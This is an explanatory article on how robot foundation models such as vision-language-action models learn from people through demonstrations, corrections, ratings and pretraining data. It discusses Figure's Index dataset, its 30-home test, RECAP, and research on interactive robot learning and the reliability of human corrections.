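# Robot foundation models that learn with people, not only for them

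## What robot foundation models learn from people, and when

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data and then use to control robots across many tasks and settings. Researchers used to train a separate controller for each robot, task and environment, on datasets orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. The best-known kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Some large models control robots without being VLAs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, plans a task and then writes and runs the code that controls the robot's arms.

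People supply much of the data a VLA learns from. They drive robots by remote control, film themselves at work, label recordings, take over when a robot makes a mistake, and tell it what to do. Most of this happens before the robot reaches the people it will work for, and researchers disagree about whether it should continue afterward.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. It can recognise a mug but has no output that moves an arm, so developers add one and train the modified model on recordings of robots.

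*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model of the same name, from the company Physical Intelligence, chooses a robot's movements. The network receives an observation $o_t$, which consists of two or three camera images, the text of the command and the robot's current joint angles. It returns an "action chunk" $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+49}]$, which is 50 successive movement commands. The policy (the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next) is a conditional distribution, $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. It has to be a distribution because there are usually several good ways to pick up a shirt, and averaging two of them can produce a bad one.

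To draw a chunk from that distribution, π0 uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk $A$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

A part of the network known as the action expert learns to predict, from the blend and the observation, the direction that leads from the noise towards the recorded movement. At run time the process starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted directions:

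$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t).$$

The result is a movement that the motors can execute. The robot carries out the chunk, or the first part of it, then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. At π0's top rate of 50 commands a second, one chunk covers one second of motion.

A person standing next to the robot can influence this loop only through the text of the command and by appearing in the camera's view. The loop doesn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

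### What people supply at each stage

Developers usually describe the life of a VLA in three stages: pretraining on broad data, post-training on narrower data, and deployment.

Pretraining classically uses demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task or driving the robot through it. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains how a model learns from a remote-controlled ("teleoperated") recording. An operator moves controls connected to the robot while software logs the robot's state and the camera images. In training, the model gets one moment of the recording and predicts the next action. The software then compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. This method is called behavioural cloning. The data fit the robot's body exactly, but every hour of data requires a robot and a person. Operators also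 often have no sense of touch through the controls, so the recordings can be clumsy, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of them end up being useful. Black and colleagues nevertheless gathered about 10,000 hours, on seven robot configurations and 68 tasks.

Video of people using their own hands is cheaper. The training data for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 includes 20,000 hours of it, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, according to Kadam and Parsa. Such video shows the order of steps and how tools are used, but it contains no motor commands. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that one model extracts a representation of the behaviour from the footage, and another module then has to decode it into actions that a particular robot body can perform.

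People also supply judgements at this stage. To train π0.7, a later Physical Intelligence model, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had annotators score the quality of recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. These labels are included in the model's prompt during training, and at run time the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This lets the developers train on failures without teaching the robot to fail. In their laundry experiments, the model trained with these labels kept improving as they added lower-quality data, while the one trained without them could get worse.

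Black and colleagues give an intuitive reason for adding a second training stage. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn how to recover from one. Broad, messy data contain many recoveries but do not teach efficient work. Pretraining on the messy data and then post-training on the polished data is meant to produce a robot that tries to work efficiently and can still recover from mistakes.

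People contribute more than curated demonstrations to post-training. For *π0.5* (2025), a model for mobile robots in homes, expert users gave "language demonstrations" by choosing a series of spoken-style commands to steer a working robot through a chore. These sequences of commands became training data for the part of the model that picks the next subtask. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a model for desktop manipulation, uses corrections. A person takes control when the robot goes wrong. The developers keep only the human-controlled stretches from episodes that ended in success, and they add each round of these to the original demonstrations to train the next policy.

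RECAP, the method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced, puts several kinds of human input together with the robot's own practice. The robot attempts a task, people label the attempt a success or a failure, and an expert may take over by remote control to fix an error. A second network, the value function $V$, learns from all of this to estimate how close a situation is to successful completion. The advantage of an action is then the reward $r$ collected over the next $N$ steps plus the change in that estimate:

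$$\text{advantage} = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t), \quad \text{averaged over possible outcomes}.$$

The software converts the number into a binary label that marks an action as better or worse, and gives the policy that label as an extra input. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, and at run time the operator sets the label to "better."

Post-training can also leave people out. The reinforcement learning stage in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) rewards the model for completing tasks in simulation, with no human rating attempts as they happen. The meaning of "post-training" also varies. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), it means a further general stage across many robots, and adapting the model to one particular robot is a later stage called fine-tuning. What it means to claim that a model "needs no post-training" therefore depends on how the paper defines the term.

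After deployment, people usually contribute only instructions, and the model's weights don't change. RECAP is a partial exception because its data come from robots at work, but its weights still change through a separate cycle of collecting data, retraining and reinstalling, and the people who intervene are experts. Kadam and Parsa compare 22 main models and find a distinctive approach to post-training in only seven.

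### Four teaching signals in one kitchen

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner et al., 2024) uses the example of a household robot that arrives pretrained and still has to learn where its new owners keep things. Suppose such a robot empties the dishwasher for a family that stores its glasses upside down on the lower shelf. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees et al., 2025) distinguishes four common ways a person could teach it.

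The owner could demonstrate by using the remote controls to put six glasses away properly while the robot records what it senses and how it moves. This gives the robot a concrete example of the right action in each situation it passed through, but not in situations that did not come up, such as a full shelf. The owner also has to be able to do the job through the controls, which some people cannot.

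A person gives a correction while the robot is already acting. If the robot reaches for the upper shelf, its owner can push the arm down, say "lower shelf", or take over for a few seconds. This takes much less effort than a full demonstration and addresses exactly what the robot is doing wrong. But the owner must notice the error and identify it accurately. A downward push might mean "this shelf" or only "not so high", and it doesn't show the robot how to do the rest of the job.

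In an evaluation, the owner watches the robot and then rates it, for example with a thumbs-down or two points out of five. Anyone can do this, and the robot can treat the score as a reward and combine it with its own practice. But a score contains little information. Two out of five could refer to the shelf, to the glasses standing the wrong way up, or to the noise. Another member of the family, or the same one on a tired evening, might have given four.

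To give a ranking, the owner compares attempts, for example by saying that the second was better than the first. This suits preferences that people can recognise but not put a number on, like how gently a glass should touch the shelf. But a ranking has no absolute scale, so if the robot chipped a glass both times, knowing that the second attempt was better is little help. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, whose wearer can hardly compare two gaits when both are uncomfortable.

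Natural language cuts across all four. "No, the lower shelf, and that was too rough" is a correction and an evaluation at once.

Of these signals, today's VLAs rely mostly on demonstrations. They also learn from evaluations, in the form of success labels and quality scores, and from corrections, in methods like RECAP. Ranking is less prominent, although Amin and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a VLA on human preferences for picking up and placing objects. By contrast, Metz and colleagues note that pairwise comparison is so common for language models that many people treat "human feedback" as a synonym for it. The people who teach VLAs are mostly teleoperators, annotators and experts working for the developer, and rarely the robots' owners.

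### From, for and with

The dishwasher robot can stand in three relations to people, and arguments about "human-centred" robots often slide between them.

A robot foundation model learns from people when it is trained on recordings of their behaviour. The operators who produced the 10,000 hours of data never met the family, and they could have finished their work before training began. In this arrangement, as Baraka and colleagues put it, "humans demonstrate and robots learn in isolation".

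A robot works for people when it carries out their requests, and it can do this very well without changing at all after it leaves the factory. If it follows a family's commands but their reactions change neither its model of them nor what it learns, the relationship is one-directional autonomy.

Learning with people requires the person and the robot to influence each other during the learning. The owner's push changes how the robot stacks glasses next week, and what the robot does changes how the owner teaches. Baraka and colleagues point to studies in which people teaching robots used strategies they would use with children, adjusting their input to what the learner seemed to have grasped. They also warn that teachers get tired and frustrated, yet current algorithms often treat them as fixed, reliable sources of information. Researchers use the term co-adaptation when person and robot each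 keep changing their behaviour in response to the other.

One robot can be in all three relations, and some systems fall between them. RECAP is closer to learning with people than plain cloning is, because the expert reacts to the current policy's mistakes and those reactions shape the next policy. But RECAP updates between rounds of data collection. One of its two networks estimates progress and the other chooses actions, and neither is designed to track how the expert changes.

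### Following an instruction is not yet learning from it

A robot that does something new because someone told it to usually hasn't learned anything, even if it looks as if it has. Most VLAs take in only the present moment, as Kadam and Parsa note, so with fixed weights a command no longer influences the policy once it drops out of the input. A correction, despite its name, teaches a robot only if something uses it as a learning signal. Hi Robot, a 2025 system from Physical Intelligence, changes course when its user corrects it live, but this doesn't require any change to its policy.

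Ai and colleagues wanted π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task absent from their robot data, though similar appliances had appeared in human video and outside datasets. Asking for the whole task at once would not work, because it has several stages and can take five minutes. So a person coached the robot through it with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", which π0.7 could follow. At this point the robot had learned nothing from the coaching, so its next attempt without the coach would have started from the same place as its first.

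The researchers then trained a second, high-level policy on the coach's recorded commands. It takes the camera images, the task and the commands issued so far, and outputs the next command. With this policy replacing the coach, the robot worked alone and roughly matched its coached performance across five tasks, without any new teleoperated data. A rough test of whether a robot has learned from a person's instructions or only followed them is to run the task again without the person.

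Baraka and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. A robot that reads people's mood with a ready-made classifier is reacting to them, and it learns from them only if their responses to its actions train the classifier during the conversation. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case, in which a VLA improves over repeated attempts during deployment while its weights stay fixed, because the record of earlier attempts becomes part of its input. By the test of running the task again, this is learning for as long as the record lasts. It is learning with people only if the record includes something they did in response to the robot.

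Three positions follow from these distinctions. Some researchers prioritize autonomy and argue that a model trained on enough varied data can do what people ask in places it has never seen, so the effort should go into training before the robot arrives. Others, including Baraka and colleagues, argue that no amount of pretraining will cover every home and every preference, so people must be able to keep teaching the robot after it arrives. A third group argues that person and robot will both adapt even if nobody plans for it, so designers should treat them as partners. One way to do this is through assistance games, which are formal models in which a robot must infer the goals of the person it helps.

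## The case for training first and deploying an autonomous robot

Developers who want to finish training a robot before deploying it see an unfamiliar home mainly as a gap in the training data. Adcock (2026), who runs the humanoid robot company Figure, calls working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". In *Introducing Index*, the company says its AI gets more capable "the same way every learned system does: with data".

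The reasoning is that no home is entirely new. A bed the robot has never seen still resembles thousands of others in its height, its bedding and the narrow gap beside the wall, so a model trained on enough beds may be able to make it without further teaching. In explaining π0.5, Physical Intelligence adds that varied data can teach a model more than movement, such as where objects belong and what steps go into making a bed, and can also transfer skills from simpler robots.

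Labour costs point the same way. *RDT2*, which introduces a model trained on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations from a hand-held device, gives the cost of adapting robots to new homes, objects and arms as a reason to build one that needs no new training for each situation. Suppose pretraining takes $F$ hours of human work, and each of $N$ households then spends $h$ hours teaching its own robot:

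$$\text{human hours per robot} = \frac{F}{N} + h.$$

As the fleet grows, the pretraining effort per robot shrinks towards zero, but the teaching time per home stays the same. At ten hours per home, 100,000 robots would need a million hours of teaching, or about 500 years of full-time work. This is a good argument against having every household teach its robot to fold towels. It is a weaker argument against teaching a robot things specific to one family, such as which shelf its glasses go on, because pretraining can't supply them.

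A fixed model is also easier to test. If every robot carries the same weights, a company can measure the failure rate once and expect roughly the same rate in similar homes. If each robot's weights changed in response to its owners, the models would soon differ, and testing one would give weaker evidence about the rest. But sharing weights also gives every robot the same flaws, and it doesn't make their movements identical, because homes look different and a model like π0 samples its movements at random from a distribution.

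### Paying people to film their chores

Figure gathers its broad data by paying people, whom it calls Creators, to film ordinary work. They download an app and record themselves making beds, stocking shelves or serving café guests. They use wearable cameras as well as phones, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Customers can also book a Creator to come and help with their chores.

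When Figure announced its Index dataset, Creators had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, slightly less than a dollar per video. The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Each 1,000 hours covered 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Figure had first tried buying data from vendors, but found they could not match the volume, variety or quality it wanted.

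Software screens the uploads for quality, and human analysts then audit samples from individual users to catch people who are gaming the filters. The software discards any segment that is too similar to one it has already accepted, rebalances the rest so that common chores don't crowd out rare ones, and adds text captions.

This is learning from people without interaction. A Creator who folds a towel for Index never sees a robot fold one, so nothing the robot does can change what the Creator shows it next. The app does give Creators feedback, but its purpose is to improve their later recordings. Figure has not removed human attention from the process. It buys that attention in advance and spreads the cost over every robot it builds, which is the $F/N$ in the formula. (Whether everyone in the videos has consented to this use is a separate problem.)

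### Thirty homes and three chores

On 17 September 2026 Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that it had pretrained on Index. The previous model, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher but relied on data from the places where it would work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). For the new test Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no training data in any of them.

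Figure trained one base model on Index from random weights, then used additional data from other locations to make a separate policy for each of three chores. The company calls the result "zero-shot". The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that this means the homes and objects were new to the robot. It had already trained on tidying, folding and bed-making.

The protocol was strict in several respects. Figure set aside the test objects before the experiments, and an AI model, with human review, checked that none appeared in the data for the three chores. Similar towels could still have appeared in Index. For each chore, Figure used one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) in all 30 homes, chosen without using test results. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed the whole chore without a human intervening for safety. The table combines the criteria from Infobae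 with the success rates from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

| Chore | What the robot had to achieve | Time limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 40% |
| Folding towels | Four corners within an inch of meeting | Three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |

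Overall, the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the technology site 爱范儿. If the attempts were independent, the sampling error would be about five percentage points either way. The uncertainty is probably larger, because attempts in the same home share furniture and lighting.

Figure also trained a comparison model with the same architecture, chore data and settings but without Index. Most press accounts give its success rate as 9%, which 腾讯科技 attributes to Figure's official blog, while Леви gives 8.3%. The published number is more likely to be 9%, because the relative gain of 522% that 爱范儿 reports fits 9% but not 8.3%. All of these figures come from the company, and Gulf News notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

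Taken at face value, the gap between 9% and 56% is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in homes it has never visited. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 also needed only half as much chore data to match the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site. This directly supports the cost argument, since Figure no longer had to collect data at each new site to get that result.

The comparison leaves two other questions open. The weaker model started from random weights, so the experiment can't show whether Index is better than other broad data. Helix 02, for instance, had started from a pretrained vision-language model. No version of the robot learned from people in the homes, so the experiment also can't show how much a few corrections from a resident would have added to the gain from pretraining.

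It is also hard to judge how far the robot had to generalise. 爱范儿 reports that none of the test tasks made up more than 1.9% of Index, but that share can still be a lot of video. At the upload rate Figure gave when it announced the dataset, 1.9% of a single day's uploads is about 820 hours before filtering.

People were present in some of the homes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, from 智东西, describes a Figure video in which staff scatter objects around a room and a person holds out the basket. The robot misses its last object, then tries again from another angle and succeeds. Its weights did not change during any of this. When a person stepped in for safety during the 30-home test, the attempt counted as a failure, whereas in RECAP, the training method that combines practice with expert takeovers, stepping in produces new training data.

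### What a video leaves out

If people's behaviour is a good source of data, far more of it already exists than any company could commission. In a position paper, *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) argue that the main bottleneck in robotics is turning this behaviour into something a robot can learn from. Several of them work at the company Motoniq.ai.

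The case starts with the scarcity of robot recordings. DROID, a dataset of about 76,000 demonstrations from hundreds of scenes, totals 350 hours. Figure's app collects that much video in about 12 minutes. But video doesn't record motor commands or the forces involved, and it often doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded.

Karcini and colleagues identify four missing "interfaces" between human behaviour and robot training. Their example of a person placing a cup on a tray helps show what each would do.

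A data interface would automatically divide the recording into events, such as reaching for the cup, touching it and grasping it, and label each event with where the cup is, what the hand is touching and how far the task has progressed. The labels need this detail because a caption like "a person places a cup on a tray" is too vague to train a controller.

An embodiment interface would translate the person's action for a different body. A two-fingered gripper can't copy a human hand, so the translation should preserve what happens to the cup. Let $s$ be the state of the objects, $u$ the physical action inferred from the recording, $a$ the robot's action, and $\Delta_g$ the change that matters for the goal $g$. The interface then looks for an action such that

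$$\Delta_g(s, a) \approx \Delta_g(s, u).$$

For a drawer, $\Delta_g$ is how far it opens, whatever the arm looks like while opening it.

A world-model interface would predict the consequences of an action before the robot tries it, such as whether a cup will stay upright once released. A generated video can look convincing but still get an object's weight or friction wrong. A reward interface would use video and language to estimate progress and success, so the robot could score an attempt without waiting for an annotator.

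Some behaviour needs less translation than this. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to navigate from human video alone. Its output was a velocity across the floor, which means much the same thing for a person and a robot, so it is easier to translate than hand movement.

*HuGE* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) is a recent example of the work involved. The researchers trained humanoid models on about 1,670 hours of human recordings and simulated robot demonstrations, then on 418 hours from real humanoids. Human recordings don't include robot joint angles, so the researchers got these by replaying the movements on a simulated robot. For a task that involved picking up and dropping a cola, they also erased the human arms from the video and drew robot hands in their place. Adding 400 of these altered human demonstrations to 110 remote-controlled ones significantly increased the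 real robot's success. Human video reduced the need for robot data but did not eliminate it. The reduction was useful because the robot's joints could overheat and shut it down during a remote-controlled recording.

Karcini and colleagues also expect recordings to teach robots about people, including how they move, use their surroundings and interact with each other. A robot could learn a good deal about everyday consideration this way before it met its owner. But it could not learn how people react to robots from recordings that have no robots in them. For example, someone who squeezes past a relative in a narrow kitchen may wait in the doorway if a humanoid is in the way.

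They object to relying on ever more robot demonstrations and ever larger policies, but their position is compatible with continuing to teach the model after deployment. They want robots at work to send failures and human corrections back into training as new supervision.

### A general model that calls a library of skills

Figure puts what it learns from people into the network that moves the robot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, tests a system without that network. Many humanoids use a vision-language model to interpret the scene and the instruction, a VLA to turn its decisions into movement commands, and a low-level controller to carry them out while keeping the robot balanced. *HomeBody* removes the VLA and has a general vision-language model, OpenAI's Astra, directly call ready-made skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer.

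The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, starts with a short instruction to look around the kitchen. Astra chooses where the robot goes while cameras and a laser scanner record the room. Astra then uses the recordings to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the kitchen that serves as a map and a memory of things no longer in view. When a person asks for something, Astra picks a skill and a target, receives a report on whether the skill worked, and decides what to do next.

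Huh and colleagues present two demonstrations in a kitchen the system had not seen before. In one, the robot gathers coffee bags on the island and throws away spoiled cartons. In the other, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks for it without saying where it is. The robot uses its stored images to find the right drawer, opens it, hands over the medicine and discards a carton.

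This result is attractive to advocates of training first. The researchers trained no new policy for the kitchen, and they can replace the general model with a better one, so the robot could improve without anyone in the house teaching it. But they would have to test the whole system again after a replacement, which gives up part of the advantage of a fixed model.

Two demonstrations in one kitchen show that the approach can work, but not how often it does. The robot is also limited to the skills in its library. Astra can combine picking and placing in a new order, but if a chore needs wiping, someone has to supply that skill. HomeBody also doesn't know enough to start work when it arrives. Like Helix 02, it collects data in the home, but it stores the data as a map instead of using them to change a policy's weights. The map records where the medicine is, but the robot would need a different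 kind of memory to learn that the owner would rather fetch it herself.

### How far is 56% from dependable?

A household robot that fails at nearly half its chores is not much help. Gulf News points out that a useful one must complete tasks almost perfectly around children, pets and hot appliances. At the success rates in Figure's test, a family that asked for each of the three chores once a day would average about 1.3 failures a day. If failures were independent, all three chores would succeed on only one day in six.

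The scoring does make the robot look less capable than it is at individual movements. Suppose a room contains 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance $p$ of putting each one away in time. A 40% success rate for the whole room then means

$$p^{14} = 0.40, \qquad p \approx 0.94.$$

So the robot may have been handling about 94% of individual toys correctly. By the same calculation, tidying the whole room 99 times out of 100 would require $p \approx 0.9993$, which means cutting the error rate per toy from about 6% to 0.07%.

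Figure's answer is to train on more data. It says its models predict physical movement more accurately as the pretraining data grow, much as language models improve with more data, and it expects the trend to continue, according to NOWnews. When it announced Index, it committed over $1 billion to data and compute over the following year, and 腾讯科技 put its later commitment to computing power for Helix at $3.5 billion. Others expect robots to close some of the gap by practising without human help.

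The rise from 9% to 56% came from pretraining alone, which makes Figure's reply a reasonable bet. But predicting movements more accurately is not the same as finishing chores, and an error rate of 0.07% per toy is far outside the range the test measured. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

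Figure's competitor 1X is taking orders for a home robot, NEO, that will arrive with only basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This lets 1X sell the robot before it is dependable, but it brings back the $h$ in the formula. 1X will need more experts as it sells more robots, unless the robots also learn from the supervision to need less of it.

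## The case for people as continuing teachers

If people have to supervise a home robot anyway, the robot may as well learn from them. Baraka and colleagues make the stronger claim that pretraining alone will never be enough, because robots will meet situations that their training didn't cover and people want different things. At one of the workshops behind this argument, Mirsky, Baraka and colleagues conjectured in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning (HIRL)* (2022) that robots in daily life would need to learn from people as well as work for them.

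The argument about unfamiliar situations has weakened. Language models train on trillions of samples, and Baraka and colleagues calculate that a robot recording 30 samples a second would need over 1,000 years to approach that number. At the upload rate Figure has announced, its app would collect 1,000 years of video in about seven months. The comparison is loose because the videos show people rather than robots, but the amount of data is a smaller obstacle than it was. The jump from 9% to 56% in Figure's test homes also suggests that broad data can prepare a robot for much of what is new in a home.

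The point about preferences has held up better, since no amount of data from other people's kitchens will show a robot where a particular family keeps its glasses. The family could tell the robot, and it could store the answer, but other preferences are harder to state in advance. Baraka and colleagues describe a leashed robot that guides a blind person. It should steer its handler around passers-by, but it shouldn't pull them away from a doctor who reaches out to examine them. How much the robot should behave like a guide dog depends on the handler.

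Baraka and colleagues also warn that the search for a general-purpose robot that works out of the box, built on foundation models and massive datasets, threatens to push interactive learning aside. They are concerned about where researchers put their effort, but they accept that large models have a place in interactive learning.

### What counts as interactive learning

They call their field human-interactive robot learning (HIRL), and a learning problem belongs to it only if it meets four conditions:

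- A1: at least one robot interacts with at least one person.
- A2: the robot learns from the interaction, so that it gets better at a given task over time.
- A3: the person acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
- A4: the robot acts or communicates in ways that influence what the person tells or shows it.

One of their examples is a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets a tool it can't use. If its owner then shows it how to use a garlic press, the request has shaped what the owner demonstrates (A4), the demonstration shapes what the robot does (A3), and the robot should do better with the garlic press next time (A2).

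In Figure's video of Helix 2.5, a robot puts objects into a basket that a person holds out. Each can affect what the other does in the moment, but the robot is not learning with the person. Its weights stay the same, so the interaction will not make it better at the task tomorrow.

RECAP uses experts' reactions to a robot's mistakes to shape the robot's next policy, and it appears to meet all four conditions. So the definition of HIRL doesn't require the teacher to own the robot or the robot to learn immediately. The argument for HIRL is mostly about ordinary users, but a company could satisfy the definition with paid staff.

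Baraka and colleagues claim this kind of learning has three benefits. The robot should need fewer samples, because a person can tell it things it would otherwise have to discover. It should fit people's preferences more closely, because they can steer it towards what they expect. And it should explore more safely, because a person can stop it before it breaks something. For example, one push on the dishwasher robot's arm could rule out the upper shelf, teach it a family habit and keep it from breaking a glass.

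All three gains depend on the quality of the teaching. Baraka and colleagues acknowledge that people can teach a robot something dangerous, by mistake or on purpose. Teaching also takes time, and much of the research in this field is on how to get more out of each lesson.

### Designing the learner around the teacher

In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey argues that robotics researchers should start from how people teach, and describes three ways his group at Virginia Tech has done this. Much of robotics instead treats learning from people as a search for a better algorithm.

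Treating learning as control means treating the policy as something that the teacher steers. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\theta^*$ the weights that would do what the teacher wants, and $e = \theta - \theta^*$ the error. After a lesson, the software changes the weights by a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce a loss $L$, which measures how badly the policy fits the teacher's examples. The error shrinks if

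$$\alpha \,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot \nabla L(\theta).$$

Suppose the policy has a single weight, the height at which the robot puts down a glass. It is set to 60 cm, the right height is 40 cm, and the owner pushes the arm down to 45 cm. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 45)^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the robot moves to 45 cm and its error falls from 20 cm to 5 cm. With $\alpha = 3$, it overshoots to 15 cm and its error grows to 25 cm. If the owner accidentally pushes the arm up, the right-hand side becomes negative and any step increases the error. Designers don't know $\theta^*$, so they can't check the condition for each lesson, but they can choose a loss for which it holds across a wide range of imperfect lessons.

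Treating learning as representation means giving the teacher a more direct way to convey the task, so the robot has less to guess. A few demonstrations of making coffee don't show whether the robot should attend to the position of the cup, its colour or the clutter on the table. Losey's group lets the teacher use words and physical markers to point out the features that matter, here the cup and the coffee machine. The policy then receives a compact summary $z$ of those features along with the state $x$, so its action is $u_R = \pi_\theta(x, z)$. Robots can also build compact models of people that capture traits such as whether someone drives aggressively, and plan around them.

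Treating learning as communication means showing the teacher what the robot has and hasn't learned. In one system, researchers wrap inflatable bags around a robot arm and train several policies on the same task. The bags inflate under the teacher's hands where the policies disagree and deflate where they agree, so the teacher can feel which part of the movement needs another demonstration.

The group chooses such signals by maximising the mutual information between the person's teaching action $u_H$ and the robot's weights:

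$$I(u_H; \theta \mid x) = H(u_H \mid x) - H(u_H \mid x, \theta).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is zero if people teach the same way regardless of what the robot has learned, and it grows as they respond to the robot's progress. This is nearly a numerical version of A4. Losey adds that communication isn't worth the effort if it could barely improve performance or if the person struggles to understand the signal.

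### Feedback that untrained people can give

Adapting a VLA to a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations by experts operating the robot remotely. Bıyık, who also co-authored the HIRL paper, argues in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that everyday users can't provide these and should be able to teach in ways that come more easily to them.

Choosing the better of two attempts is one easy way to teach. The software assumes that people usually pick the attempt with the higher reward $R$, but sometimes don't:

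$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

It then uses the answers to estimate $R$. But an answer to a two-way question contains at most one bit of information, so even a perfectly consistent person would need to give at least 10 answers to single out one of 1,000 equally likely sets of preferences. Bıyık and collaborators made this process about ten times more data-efficient than earlier methods by having the robot ask the question it expects to learn the most from. Bıyık concedes that preferences still provide much less information than expert demonstrations.

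People more often teach each other by talking or by doing the task themselves than by comparing attempts. A person can make a comment such as "larger slices" after watching only one attempt, and the comment also shows what they care about. Bıyık reports that learning from such comments was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons.

A system called HAND learns from a video of someone doing the task with their own hand. It traces the hand's path, then searches a library of earlier robot recordings for movements that follow a similar path near similar objects. It uses those recordings to adjust a small fraction of the policy's weights. With one hand demonstration, a real robot arm could learn a long task in under four minutes, and the demonstration was about five times faster to collect than a remote-controlled one. However, HAND depends on its library, because the hand video can't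 supply a useful movement that is missing from the recordings.

Some feedback requires no deliberate teaching. The University of Southern California's robotics centre, USC RASC, describes a study in which 25 people designed signals for a robot that finds lost items, such as the sound it makes when it succeeds. The researchers recorded which options people tried on the robot and which they ignored. A model trained on those choices later learned the preferences of 40 new users with 80% less data than methods that had not used the choices.

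These figures show that one way of learning from people can be much more efficient than another. Because they compare teaching with other teaching or learning methods, they don't establish that it works better than further pretraining.

Bıyık's most ambitious proposal, MILE, also learns from the moments when a person could have stepped in and didn't. In simplified form, it assumes

$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\big(Q(\text{person's action}) - Q(\text{robot's expected action}) - c\big),$$

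where $Q$ is the value of an action, $c$ is the effort of intervening and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If the person does nothing, the robot can infer that what it was about to do was probably good enough. This gives it far more data, provided that people hold back for the reasons the model assumes.

### Do people correct robots reliably?

Even experts can be awkward teachers. In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay cites research in which commercial pilots flew the same task so differently that it was more practical to train a separate policy for each pilot than to pool their data. People also have trouble describing how they make decisions.

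This variation is manageable if each person is consistent. Gombolay describes MIND MELD, a method that estimates whether a teacher tends to correct too early, too late, too much or too little, and compensates. Compensating would be harder if a person's corrections changed with the robot's behaviour.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different hole at any time. Half of them supervised a competent robot that would have succeeded unaided on 75% of attempts, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded on 25%.

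The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some participants saw "predictable" motion, in which the arm took a short, efficient path. Others saw "legible" motion, in which it exaggerated its direction early to show where it was heading, or "illegible" motion, in which it first headed for the wrong places. Each of the six combinations had ten participants. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

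They expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| Robot | Failures people did not correct | Successes people corrected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on 25% of attempts | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Succeeds on 75% of attempts | 2.8% | 9.8% |

People also let the weaker robot get closer to failure before they intervened. When the robots moved predictably, people stepped in with about 5% of the weaker robot's path remaining, compared with 14% for the stronger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the stronger robot to a higher standard and gave the weaker one the benefit of the doubt. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against fatigue as an explanation, although the weaker robot did need three times as many corrections.

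Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With only ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The timing results are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treated each person's many corrections as independent.

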